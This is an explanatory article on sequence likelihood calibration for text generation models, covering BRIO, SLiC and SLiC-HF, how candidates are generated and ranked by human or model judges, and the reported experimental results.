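# Calibrating sequence likelihood to human rankings: rank, margin and list losses for text generation models

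## What sequence likelihood calibration is and what problem it addresses

Sequence likelihood calibration is a training stage for language models that write text from an input, for example by summarizing an article or answering a question. It follows supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts that people wrote. In calibration, the model generates several candidate texts for each input. A person, a trained model or an automatic score then ranks the candidates, and training with a loss function raises the probability of the better ones relative to the worse ones. Researchers at Google introduced the method under this name in 2022 and adapted it to human preferences in 2023. It is closely related to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a better-known method that also trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse texts.

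### Sequence likelihood

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the input and on what it has written so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text y gives the probability of the whole text for an input x:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

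This product is the sequence likelihood. It is tiny for all but very short texts, so researchers usually take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

Suppose the input is a notice about rail delays and the summary has three tokens, "Trains run late". The model gives 0.5 to the first token, 0.4 to the second and 0.8 to the third. The sequence likelihood is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the log-likelihood is −0.69 − 0.92 − 0.22 = −1.83. Another candidate, "Trains run early", shares the first two tokens, but its last token has a probability of only 0.02. Its likelihood is 0.004 and its log-likelihood is −5.52. The accurate summary's log-likelihood is 3.69 higher, and calibration aims to make better candidates reliably more likely, as they are here.

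Long texts tend to have lower likelihoods than short ones, regardless of quality, because each additional token multiplies the likelihood by a number no greater than one. Some methods therefore use length normalization, which divides the log-likelihood by the length of the text or by a power of that length.

### What maximum likelihood training leaves out

Supervised fine-tuning normally uses maximum likelihood. The dataset pairs each input with one reference text, and training minimizes the negative log-likelihood of the references, summed over the dataset:

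loss = − Σ log P(reference text | input)

At each position, the target probability is 1 for the reference token and 0 for every other token in the vocabulary, so a near-synonym of the right word counts as just as wrong as gibberish.

*BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that a summarization model with zero loss would give zero probability to every summary except the reference. A summary with a clumsy phrase would then have the same probability as one with the wrong person's name. Real models don't reach zero loss, and they spread probability over many texts. But how they divide it between the clumsy summary and the false one is a by-product of generalization, because the loss includes neither summary.

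Most datasets for text generation supply only one target text for each input. In *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, the paper that introduced sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) observed that if each input had many targets, a model could learn from their relative frequencies how probable each should be. A common workaround, label smoothing, moves a little of the target probability away from the reference token, but it spreads that share evenly over the rest of the vocabulary and so carries no information about which alternatives are good.

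A second problem, exposure bias, compounds the first. The model is trained to predict each token from the preceding reference tokens, but when it generates text it predicts each token from its own earlier output, including any mistakes. Its probabilities are therefore least reliable on the texts it has to compare.

Beam search, a standard way of generating text, uses the model's likelihoods to compare candidates. It keeps several partial texts as it goes and returns the text with the highest likelihood. If higher likelihood doesn't correspond to higher quality, the search can discard a good text it had already found, and a wider search can even return a worse one. Practitioners have long worked around this with length normalization, rules against repeated phrases and careful tuning of the number of beams.

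### How well uncalibrated models rank texts

Liu and colleagues measured this problem in their BRIO experiments. They used BART, a pretrained model fine-tuned to summarize news from CNN and the Daily Mail, to generate candidate summaries for each article. They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to the best and worst candidates, as judged by ROUGE, a score of word overlap with the reference. BART assigned a higher probability to the better candidate 54.80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A model they trained on ranked candidates did so 79.63% of the time.

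The best candidates averaged 53.99 on ROUGE-1, which counts single words, and the worst averaged 33.48, so BART was close to guessing even on pairs that were far apart in score. Because ROUGE supplied both the training order and the test order, the 79.63% shows that a model can learn to rank by a given score, but not that it can rank as people would. Finer distinctions also stayed hard. Over 16 of its own candidates per article, BART's probabilities had an average rank correlation with ROUGE of 0.047, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The trained model reached 0.184, which is several times higher but still low.

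The problem persists in newer and larger models. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often models gave a higher likelihood to the answer that people or other judges had marked as the better of two. Before further fine-tuning, the models rarely scored well on common datasets. Fine-tuning them on the preferred answers alone did not raise their scores significantly, as one would expect if models need to train on comparisons between better and worse answers.

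Most preference-trained models also scored below 60%. On one dataset, four such models of about 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, scored 40% to 42%, or 53% to 54% with length normalization. Scores can fall below chance because the preferred answer in such data is usually the longer one. Chen and colleagues rightly do not recommend the measure as a test of a model's quality, since a model may write well and still rank two texts from other systems incorrectly.

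In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) tested whether more likely answers are more often correct in recent models, using the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families and six benchmarks of mathematics, science, medicine, code and instruction following. Across the questions in a benchmark, answers with higher likelihood were more often correct, at least for post-trained models. Among 32 answers to the same question, this link mostly disappeared, with correlations scattered evenly around zero on every benchmark except MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. Consistent with this, giving more probable answers more weight in a vote often produced worse results than a plain majority vote.

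The two findings are consistent if a high likelihood mainly indicates an easy question. The second finding is the relevant one here because calibration always compares texts written for the same input. Correctness on a benchmark is narrower than quality as people judge it, but it does not depend on the wording of a reference text.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

In most of machine learning, calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the predictions a well-calibrated model makes with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. In sequence likelihood calibration, the word instead means that better texts have higher likelihoods than worse texts for the same input, regardless of the absolute level of the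 probabilities.

A model's confidence can match its accuracy even if it ranks candidates poorly, and it can rank them well even if its confidence doesn't match its accuracy. A generator that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have perfectly matched confidence and accuracy, as Liu and colleagues remark, but it would write nonsense. Conversely, doubling the log-likelihood of every candidate changes every probability but not the candidates' order.

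Sequence-level and token-level calibration can improve together. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, BART's average confidence in its tokens was 0.74, but its accuracy was 0.37. Training on rankings cut the token-level expected calibration error from 0.41 to 0.27. Liu and colleagues caution that the general relation between the two kinds of calibration remains unsettled.

The ranking sense of "calibration" is still in use. Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, use the term for a method that trains translation models to raise the correlation between a translation's log-likelihood and its quality score. This requires somewhat more than ranking translations correctly, because the correlation also depends on how far apart the scores are.

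### The usual route from human comparisons

The established way to train a model on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read two texts for the same input and choose the better one. Developers then train a reward model on these choices. It gives each text a score r, and its training minimizes −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)), where σ is the logistic function, so that preferred texts score higher. A reinforcement learning algorithm, traditionally Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), then has the language model write new texts, scores them with the reward model and updates the language model to raise those scores. A penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, discourages large departures from the original language model. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF as now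 one part of a longer post-training process, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It also contrasts instruction tuning, which updates a model token by token towards one specific answer, with preference training, which works on whole responses and includes examples of what to avoid. Calibration differs from instruction tuning in the same way.

### The objective and the procedure

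Calibration works on whole responses too, but it does without the reinforcement learning loop. Zhao and colleagues wrote its objective in a general form in 2022:

total loss = calibration loss + λ × regularization loss

The calibration loss takes an input, its candidates and their ranking, and it falls as the candidates' likelihoods move towards the ranked order. The regularization loss keeps the model close to the fine-tuned model it started from, either by keeping the reference text probable or by penalizing changes in the token probabilities. The weight λ sets the balance between the two losses.

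The second term is meant to preserve the model's ability to write fluent text. Without it, a loss that depends only on the gap between two log-likelihoods can improve even when both fall, as long as that of the worse text falls further. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained on their ranking loss alone could still score summaries but could no longer be used to generate them.

The full procedure runs as follows.

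1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the reference texts. The result is the starting model.
2. Have the starting model generate several candidates for each training input. The SLiC experiments used 15, and the later work with human feedback mostly used 8.
3. Rank the candidates with human judgments, a model trained on such judgments, or an automatic score.
4. Choose a calibration loss and a regularization loss, and continue training the starting model on their weighted sum.
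5. Check the calibrated model on inputs it has not trained on.

Steps 2 and 3 happen once, before calibration training begins, whereas PPO keeps generating and scoring new texts as the model changes. Doing these steps once is simpler, but the candidates all come from the starting model, so they become less representative of the model's output as training changes it.

### From BRIO to SLiC-HF

BRIO already had most of these parts. Liu and colleagues ranked candidate summaries by ROUGE, applied a loss to their length-normalized likelihoods across the whole ranked list, and added the ordinary maximum likelihood loss to preserve the model's ability to generate text. On the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, this raised BART's ROUGE-1 from 44.29 to 47.78, a record at the time.

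Later in 2022, SLiC turned the idea into a general third stage after pretraining and fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues compared four calibration losses, including BRIO's list loss, and dropped length normalization. They ranked candidates by how similar the model's internal representations of them were to those of the reference, instead of using ROUGE. They applied the method to question answering, question generation and the description of structured data as well as summarization. Calibration raised a 2-billion-parameter model's score on the same news articles from 44.31 to 47.97, barely above the score BRIO achieved with a much smaller model. SLiC's breadth and simplicity are therefore stronger arguments for it than its score.

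Both methods assumed that a text closer to the reference is better. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) dropped that assumption. Reference summaries often come from the web and may be mediocre, and several studies had found that people preferred the summaries of RLHF-trained models to the references. A similarity score cannot rate a text above its reference, even when the text is better. SLiC-HF kept the general objective but replaced the similarity score with human preferences, taken from 64,000 comparisons that people had made between other models' summaries for an earlier project.

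DPO appeared in the same year. According to Lambert, it became popular in late 2023, once developers had found suitable learning rates, and many variants followed.

### The SLiC experiments

Much of the evidence about which loss, regularization and candidates work best comes from one set of experiments in the 2022 SLiC paper. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a PEGASUS model of about 500 million parameters, pretrained for summarization, on four summarization datasets. They then calibrated it in different ways and measured the results on each dataset's validation set.

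| Dataset | Input | Training examples | Average summary length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | News articles | 287,000 | 50 words |
| XSUM | BBC articles | 203,000 | 22 words |
| RedditTIFU-long | Informal stories from Reddit | 34,000 | 21 words |
| SAMSum | Chat dialogues | 14,732 | 21 words |

Their summary measure combines three versions of ROUGE, which count shared single words (R1), count shared word pairs (R2) and measure the longest shared sequence of words (RL). They took the geometric mean of the three scores for each dataset (the cube root of R1 × R2 × RL), then averaged the results over the four datasets. They reported each variant's relative gain over the model that had only been fine-tuned. That baseline works out to about 32.2 points, so a gain of 4% is roughly 1.3 points of combined ROUGE.

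Gains are comparable only within a group of variants, because Zhao and colleagues held the other settings constant inside each group but changed them between groups. They tuned the learning rate and margin for each loss when comparing calibration losses, but fixed both when comparing regularization terms. As a result, the same combination of rank loss and cross-entropy term has a gain of 4.27% in one group and 4.06% in the other. The results table has one figure per variant and no spread over repeated runs, so differences of a few tenths of a percentage point are weak grounds for preferring one variant to another. All the gains are also measured in ROUGE, which would not reward a variant for producing summaries that people like better but whose wording is further from the reference.

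## Producing candidates and ranking them by human preference

### The starting checkpoint

Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during fine-tuning, and calibration starts from one of them. They can pick the checkpoint whose generated texts score highest on ROUGE, or the one with the lowest perplexity on held-out data. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token of the reference texts, so a low value means the model predicts those texts well.

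In the SLiC experiments, Zhao and colleagues gained 4.93% over the fine-tuned model when they selected the checkpoint by perplexity and 3.96% when they selected it by ROUGE. Most of the difference comes from CNN/DailyMail, where selecting by perplexity gave a ROUGE-2 score of 24.02 instead of 22.66. On the other three datasets, the scores differed by about 0.2 points or less. Perplexity is the better default because it did not noticeably lower scores on those three datasets and a developer can compute it without generating text. SLiC-HF also used it.

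### Generating the candidates

The starting model next generates several candidates for each training input. Zhao and colleagues compared ordinary beam search with diverse beam search and nucleus sampling for this step. Diverse beam search splits the search into groups and penalizes similarity between them. Nucleus sampling draws each token at random from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, which excludes very unlikely tokens.

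Beam search gave a gain of 3.70%, nucleus sampling 3.51% and diverse beam search 3.26%. The highest and lowest differ by only about 0.14 points of combined ROUGE, and the best method varied by dataset. Nucleus sampling was slightly ahead on the Reddit stories, for example.

The order is still a little surprising, because earlier systems that generated candidates and had a second model pick the best one had worked better with more varied candidates, and the BRIO experiments also used diverse beam search. One possible reason is that a calibrated model usually generates its final text with beam search, so beam search candidates are closest to the texts it has to compare in use. Zhao and colleagues found slightly better results when the candidates and the final text were generated by the same method. But models calibrated on either kind of candidate worked well with both methods, so the choice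 is not critical.

For SLiC-HF, Zhao and colleagues switched to a simpler sampling method. At each step, the model drew from its 40 most probable tokens with a temperature of 0.7, which shifts probability towards the most likely of them.

Every calibration method needs candidates of differing quality for the same input, because otherwise there is nothing to rank. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Human Preferences via a Bayesian Approach*, checked for such differences in models that write supportive replies to people in distress. They generated ten candidates for each of 1,000 inputs and found that candidates for the same input had both high and low preference scores but similar likelihoods, a mismatch that calibration is meant to correct.

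### How many candidates, and how fresh

Generating and ranking more candidates takes more compute, and in SLiC-HF it improved results only slightly. The experiments used Reddit posts, each with a short "TL;DR" summary as its reference text, and measured the win rate, which is how often a ranking model preferred the calibrated model's summary to the reference. Going from 8 candidates per post to 64 raised the win rate only from 86.21% to 86.41%. With 8 candidates, enlarging the model that writes the summaries from 770 million to 11 billion parameters raised it much more, from 86.21% to 96.10%.

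Using more candidates can hurt performance. When Wang and colleagues tried 5, 10, 15 and 20 candidates, performance first rose and then fell. They attribute the drop to near-duplicates in large sets, which the model may learn to separate by trivial differences. They used diverse beam search, and random sampling may produce near-duplicates at a different rate.

After calibration, a developer can generate new candidates from the updated model and calibrate it again. Liu and colleagues did this once in the BRIO experiments on CNN/DailyMail, calling the result BRIO-Loop. The second round raised ROUGE-1 from 47.78 to 48.01 and ROUGE-2 from 23.55 to 23.80, whereas the first had raised ROUGE-1 by about 3.5 points. They tested statistical significance against the original BART model but not against the first round, so even this small improvement is uncertain. Later work on preferences found much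 larger second-round gains, which are described below in the comparison of candidate sources.

### Two routes from human comparisons to training pairs

Zhao and colleagues turned SLiC-HF's human comparisons of other models' summaries into training pairs in two ways.

The direct route uses the human comparisons as they are. For each post, it treats the summary that people preferred as the better text and the other as the worse one. It needs no auxiliary model and no output from the starting model, so it is about as simple to engineer as ordinary fine-tuning. The drawback is that the pairs contain other models' writing. The model being trained might never produce such texts, so learning to rank them may not help it rank its own. Zhao and colleagues suspected this mismatch when summaries grew steadily longer during direct training.

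The sample-and-rank approach trains a judge model on the human comparisons. The starting model writes 8 summaries for each post in the fine-tuning data, the judge model ranks them, and calibration uses the resulting pairs. This approach can cover any number of new posts without further human work, and the pairs contain the model's own summaries. However, it depends on the judge model ranking summaries accurately even when they differ from those it was trained on.

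Sample-and-rank removes the reinforcement learning loop but still needs a judge, which is a model trained on human comparisons. Only the direct route removes the judge. SLiC-HF used a judge with 11 billion parameters because smaller ones did not train reliably. The model that wrote the summaries had 770 million. The direct route therefore needs no reward model, while sample-and-rank avoids one only in the narrow sense that its judge may compare two texts instead of scoring one.

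### Ranking model or reward model

Zhao and colleagues built both the reward model and the ranking model from the same pretrained model, T5-XXL. The reward model takes a post and one summary and outputs "Good" or "Bad". It was trained with every preferred summary labeled "Good" and every rejected one labeled "Bad", and the probability of "Good" is the summary's score. The ranking model takes a post and two summaries, marked A and B, and outputs the letter of the better one. Its training data include each pair in both orders, so the order doesn't indicate which summary is better.

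On held-out human comparisons, the ranking model agreed with people 73.23% of the time and the reward model 71.34%. People judged the summaries in pairs, and splitting each comparison into separate "Good" and "Bad" labels loses information. The labels can place a poor summary above a decent one if the poor one beat a worse summary and the decent one lost to an excellent summary.

Even the better judge disagrees with people on more than a quarter of pairs. Using a different model doesn't remove much of this error. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a judge based on Google's PaLM 2-S on the same kind of data. It agreed with people on 76.07% of pairs for summaries and 70.18% for conversations with an AI assistant, the latter barely above the 69.75% of a T5-XXL ranking model. Part of the remaining error probably reflects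 disagreement among the people who supplied the comparisons, which no judge could predict.

### From comparisons to an order

A reward model gives each candidate a score, so sorting them is easy. A ranking model only compares two texts at a time, so SLiC-HF runs a knockout tournament. With four candidates, it might compare them in two pairs and then compare the two winners.

| Call to the ranking model | Winner | Training pair (better, worse) |
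|---|---|---|
| Summary 1 against summary 2 | Summary 1 | 1, 2 |
| Summary 3 against summary 4 | Summary 4 | 4, 3 |
| Summary 1 against summary 4 | Summary 1 | 1, 4 |

Three calls produce three pairs. In general, m candidates take m − 1 calls and yield m − 1 pairs, because each comparison eliminates one candidate. The tournament doesn't produce a full order, because summaries 2 and 3 are never compared, and neither are 2 and 4. The judge's top choices also appear in more pairs. With eight candidates, the overall winner appears in three of the seven pairs, each time as the better text.

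Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the later rounds help by comparing the full tournament with its first round alone, training on Reddit posts with the DPO loss. They judged the resulting summaries against the references using both the ranking model that had supplied the training labels and PaLM 2-L, a general language model given a few worked examples of the task.

| Candidates | Rounds used | Win rate, ranking model | Win rate, PaLM 2-L |
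|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | First only | 88.63% | 68.51% |
| 8 | All | 90.69% | 68.57% |
| 64 | First only | 88.91% | 68.84% |
| 64 | All | 91.14% | 71.08% |

With 8 candidates, the later rounds helped only according to the ranking model, which is weak evidence because the training had aimed at that model's choices. With 64 candidates and the full tournament, the PaLM 2-L win rate was about 2.5 points higher than either result for 8. This qualifies the SLiC-HF finding that 64 candidates bring almost no gain, which Zhao and colleagues measured only with their ranking model. Here too, the ranking model's measure changed by less than half a point between the two full tournaments. Extra candidates may help more than ranking-model scores indicate, though generating eight times as much text is still a lot of computation for 2.5 points.

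*LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses a ranking model to compare every candidate with every other and scores each candidate by its average probability of winning. This gives a complete order with graded differences, which some list losses need. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates. Eight candidates form 28 pairs, four times as many as a tournament compares. *OffSeeker* (2026), a paper on training agents to do online research, is much more selective. For each task, it forms four pairs by matching the fine-tuned model's two highest-scoring attempts with its two lowest-scoring ones, then keeps only the pairs whose scores differ. This produced about 21,000 pairs for training with DPO. These pairs provide clear contrasts but don't train the model to distinguish between two good attempts.

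### Results on Reddit summaries

Zhao and colleagues compared the two routes with each other and with further fine-tuning, the simplest way to use preference data. In further fine-tuning, the model trains only on the better texts, as if they were references. The table gives win rates against the reference summaries, as judged by the ranking model. All the calibrated models in the table used the reference summaries for their cross-entropy term.

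| Training | Average words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6 | 44.96% |
| Further fine-tuning on summaries people preferred | 31.2 | 51.65% |
| Further fine-tuning on the best of 8 candidates, by reward model | 27.7 | 63.24% |
| Further fine-tuning on the best of 8 candidates, by ranking model | 28.3 | 65.43% |
| Direct calibration on human pairs | 41.0 | 82.92% |
| Sample-and-rank, by reward model | 38.4 | 82.42% |
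| Sample-and-rank, by ranking model | 38.0 | 86.21% |

The largest difference is between fine-tuning and calibration. The fine-tuned model (65.43%) and the calibrated model (86.21%) learned from the same kind of data, 8 candidates ordered by the ranking model. Fine-tuning used only the top-ranked candidate, while calibration also used lower-ranked ones and scored about 21 points higher. On the human data, the gap was 31 points. Some of the advantage may come from length, since the calibrated models wrote summaries about a third longer than those of the models fine-tuned on the best candidates.

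The evidence comparing the two routes is weaker. The ranking model both ordered the pairs behind the 86.21% result and judged that result, which favors its pairs over the reward model's pairs and the human pairs. Summary length did not settle during direct training, so Zhao and colleagues also used the ranking model to pick the best checkpoint for the direct route, which scored 82.92%. A developer with no judge would have to choose the checkpoint some other way. Still, the reward-model version reached only 82.42%, about the same as the direct route, so a learned judge did not guarantee an advantage. The better of the two sample-and-rank versions also did better in separate human comparisons with a PPO-trained model.

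Human raters confirmed the main result. For 100 posts, crowd workers compared the reference summary with summaries from the starting model, a model fine-tuned further on the best candidates, and a sample-and-rank model. They chose the sample-and-rank summary as the best 73% of the time, the reference 13% and each of the others 5%. On a scale from 1 to 5, average quality was 3.82 for the sample-and-rank model and 3.32 for the further fine-tuned one. The test did not include the direct route, so it does not show which route people prefer.

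### When people compared the two routes

Liu, Zhao and colleagues ran that comparison a few months later. They trained models on pairs from both routes, and added a third source of pairs meant to bring the candidates closer to the kind of text that training aims for. They generated 64 candidates from the starting model and kept 8 of them by rejection sampling. A candidate with score r survives with probability

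exp((r − r_max) / β)

where r_max is the highest score among the candidates not yet accepted. The constant β sets how much the judge's scores count, and they used 0.5. A candidate that scores 0.25 below the best then has a 61% chance of survival, and one that scores 1 below has a 14% chance. If β is very large, every candidate survives and the method turns into ordinary sample-and-rank. If β is close to zero, only the top candidate survives, which puts complete trust in the judge.

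Raters saw one answer from each of the three models, chose the best and scored each answer's quality from 1 to 5. The results below are for models trained with the DPO loss.

| Task | Training pairs | Chosen as best | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Direct | 21% | 3.84 |
| | Sample-and-rank | 10% | 3.74 |
| | Rejection sampling | 48% | 4.02 |
| Assistant dialogue | Direct | 15% | 3.04 |
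| | Sample-and-rank | 22% | 3.21 |
| | Rejection sampling | 31% | 3.37 |

On Reddit summaries, people preferred the direct route to plain sample-and-rank, although sample-and-rank had scored higher with both automatic judges (88.63% to 84.35% with the ranking model, and 69.02% to 67.72% with PaLM 2-L). In a three-way choice, two similar systems can split the vote, so sample-and-rank may have lost some votes to rejection sampling. But the direct route also received higher scores in the separate quality ratings, and the order was the same for a version trained with a hinge loss, the family to which SLiC's rank loss belongs.

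On dialogue, people and automatic judges both preferred sample-and-rank to direct training, and the gap in the automatic results was large. With SLiC's own loss, the win rate measured by the ranking model was 80.82% for sample-and-rank and 35.95% for direct training. Overall, sample-and-rank is not reliably better than direct training, but it seems much less likely to perform very badly. Filtering the candidates by rejection sampling beat both methods on both tasks, but it required generating 64 candidates per input and relying on the ranking model both to select the candidates and to label them.

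### The model's own texts or other models' texts

One route uses human labels on other models' texts, and the other uses a judge's labels on the model's own texts. An experiment has to use the same judge for both kinds of text to find out which is better to train on. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, did this with PairRM, a model that compares two answers. They used it to label the answers in UltraFeedback, a public collection of other models' responses (off-policy data), and new answers to the same prompts from the model being trained (on-policy data).

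They trained three models and tested them on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated benchmark that reports a length-corrected win rate against reference answers. The table gives these win rates, in percent, before training and after one round.

| Model | Before | DPO, others' texts | DPO, own texts | SLiC-HF, others' texts | SLiC-HF, own texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 24.59 | 27.73 | 34.04 | 28.88 | 31.06 |
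| Zephyr 7B | 8.12 | 20.77 | 13.70 | 17.73 | 15.26 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.81 | 5.97 | 4.21 | 5.97 | 5.32 |

The strongest model learned more from its own texts, while the two weaker ones learned more from other models' texts. Phi-2 got worse when trained on its own texts. The pattern holds for both training methods, but the differences are smaller with SLiC-HF.

After a first round of DPO on other models' texts, a second round on Zephyr's own texts raised its win rate from 20.77% to 33.28%, while a second round on other models' texts raised it only to 23.77%. Zephyr reached just 19.16% after two rounds on its own texts. Llama-3 did best with its own texts in both rounds, reaching 44.52% with DPO and 39.46% with SLiC-HF. These second-round gains are much larger than BRIO-Loop's, perhaps because similarity to one reference leaves less room for improvement than a preference judge does.

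Sun and colleagues explain the results by dividing training into two stages. At first, the model rarely writes a good answer, so it learns little from comparing its own answers and needs varied examples from elsewhere. Once it can write good answers, the quality of the candidates matters more than their variety. To test this, they trained Zephyr on answers from Llama-3, which were better than those in UltraFeedback but less varied. In the first round, the Llama-3 answers raised the win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a round on UltraFeedback, the Llama-3 answers raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for UltraFeedback. Neither set of answers came from Zephyr itself, so the quality and variety of the texts seem to matter more than their source.

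They also propose a test that takes little compute and is run before training. For each prompt, the judge compares two of the model's own answers with two from the outside collection. If the model's own answers win more than half of these comparisons, the developer should train on them, and otherwise on the outside collection. At the start, the model's own answers won 62% of comparisons for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2, which predicted the better source in each case. The test failed once with DPO. After a round of training on its own answers, Zephyr won 58% of comparisons, but the outside answers still led to a better model.

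SLiC-HF failed seriously once in these experiments, when Llama-3 was trained first on other models' texts and then on its own. Its score fell to 12.66%, about half what it was before either round of training. With DPO, the same sequence reached 40.57%. One failure is little evidence of how often this happens, but it is a reason to check the model after each round.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, looked at the two texts in a pair separately. When they kept the preferred texts fixed and varied the quality of the rejected ones, DPO's results hardly changed. When they kept the rejected texts fixed and improved the preferred ones, the results improved consistently. Their mathematical analysis points the same way. If the preferred and rejected texts for an input x come independently from two distributions, the model that minimizes DPO's loss is

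π(y | x) ∝ (π_better(y | x) / π_worse(y | x))^(1/β) × π_start(y | x)

Here π_better and π_worse are the distributions of preferred and rejected texts, π_start is the starting model, and β in this formula controls how close training keeps the model to π_start. The formula raises the probability of texts that are more common among the preferred texts than the rejected ones. If β is 1 and the rejected texts come from the starting model, π_worse and π_start cancel, and the model can at best imitate the preferred texts.

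This suggests that the quality of the candidates limits sample-and-rank. A tournament among mediocre candidates can only select the best of them, and training pushes the model towards that one. Better candidates from another source, or a filter such as rejection sampling, raise this limit. Pan and colleagues derived the result for DPO, whose optimum differs from that of SLiC's rank loss, but the results of Sun and colleagues with SLiC-HF are consistent with the same limit. Pan and colleagues also warn, citing earlier work, that relying too heavily on a model's own outputs can destabilize training.

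### AI judges in place of people

Sun and colleagues used no human labels in their experiments. PairRM replaced human judges throughout, and an automated benchmark measured the outcome. Using the same judge for both sets of texts is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the candidates. But the results show which texts move a model towards PairRM's preferences, and people might have ranked the same answers differently.

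SLiC-HF works with any source of rankings because it requires only a label for which text in each pair is better. Zhao and colleagues note that it can use judgments from a large language model in the same way as human ones. An AI judge removes the need to collect human comparisons for each new task, which is the main remaining expense of sample-and-rank.

Training may follow the judge's preferences even where they differ from people's. In a small example from the Reddit results of Liu, Zhao and colleagues, PaLM 2-L rated sample-and-rank 1.3 points above the direct route, while human raters chose the direct route twice as often. PaLM 2-L did agree with people that rejection sampling was the best source of pairs on both tasks. An AI judge may therefore separate clearly different texts well enough but be unreliable on close ones, and a tournament's later rounds consist largely of close comparisons.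 A reasonable precaution is to have people label a sample of the model's own candidates and measure how often the judge agrees with their labels before using its rankings.

### When annotators disagree

So far each pair has had one correct answer, but people often disagree about which text is better. The usual remedy is a majority vote, which treats a 2–1 split the same as a unanimous verdict. Soft labels preserve the split, so if two of three annotators accept a text, its target is 0.67. But with only a few annotators, one unusual opinion changes a soft label substantially.

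Wang and colleagues proposed a Bayesian preference model to correct for this. It classifies each text as acceptable or unacceptable and treats the annotators' split as a first estimate of what people in general would say. For each class, the training target is

target ∝ annotators' share × model's current prediction ÷ model's average prediction for that class

Suppose two of three annotators accept a reply. The model currently gives it a 0.9 probability of being acceptable, and its average over all replies is 0.6. The weight for "acceptable" is 0.67 × 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.00, and the weight for "unacceptable" is 0.33 × 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.08. Scaled to add up to 1, the target for "acceptable" becomes 0.92 instead of 0.67. The dissenting vote counts for less because the model, after training on similar replies, gives this one a high probability of being acceptable. If that probability were below the 0.6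 average, the same formula would give the dissenting vote more weight.

They trained this model on about 17,000 supportive replies, each labeled by two to four experts. The model then ranked ten candidates per input, and they used the rankings to calibrate three reply-writing models with a list loss like BRIO's. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with preference models trained on majority votes, on soft labels, and on each annotator's label as a separate example. The model trained on separate labels gave the candidates scores too close together to order them sensibly. A ranking function therefore needs to separate the candidates for a single input as well as agree with annotators.

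Human raters then assessed 100 replies from each version of the strongest model. They rated overall quality and estimated how many people would find the reply helpful, both on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Preference model | Overall quality | Estimated consensus |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.598 | 2.693 |
| Majority vote | 2.598 | 2.763 |
| Soft labels | 2.568 | 2.747 |
| Bayesian | 2.637 | 2.783 |

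The Bayesian version scored highest on both measures, but it beat majority voting by only 0.02 points in estimated consensus. With 100 replies and three raters for each, a difference that small could easily be chance. On a second task, writing short moral rules for chatbots, estimated consensus was 2.428 for the starting model, 2.502 with soft labels and 2.555 with the Bayesian model. The training labels for this task came from a single annotator's guess at how many people would agree with each rule, so they recorded expected rather than actual disagreement.

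Calibrating on preference rankings raised estimated consensus in every version that Wang and colleagues tested with raters, however they combined the labels. The Bayesian correction had small but consistent advantages. The case for it is strongest when there are few annotators and their opinions differ widely, as with emotional support. A developer with many annotators per text would need it less.

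## Ranking candidates by similarity to a reference text

When a dataset includes reference texts, candidates can be ranked without human judgments by using an automatic score to measure how close each one is to its reference, then sorting by that score. Calibration can use rankings for a whole training set, which would be expensive to collect from people. The CNN/DailyMail training set, for example, has 287,000 articles, each with a reference summary. With 15 candidates per article, a knockout tournament would take about 4 million human comparisons, some 60 times the 64,000 behind SLiC-HF.

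The saving from automatic scores matters less if a few training inputs are enough. Liu and colleagues trained BRIO on only 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Averaged over three runs, BART's ROUGE-1 rose from 44.29 to 45.81, more than two-fifths of the gain from the full training set, though they used another 1,000 articles to choose the settings. On XSUM, they needed 1,000 training articles to get any improvement, and it was smaller (from 47.46 to 47.95). People could rank the candidates for 100 articles by hand, so the cost advantage of automatic scores is clearest when a developer wants the whole gain or has many tasks to cover.

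### ROUGE

ROUGE counts the n-grams, or runs of n words, that a candidate shares with the reference. Precision is the number of shared n-grams divided by the number in the candidate, and recall is the same number divided by the number in the reference. The usual score is their harmonic mean, the F-measure:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of consecutive words they share. ROUGE-L replaces this count with the length of the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. Papers usually multiply the scores by 100.

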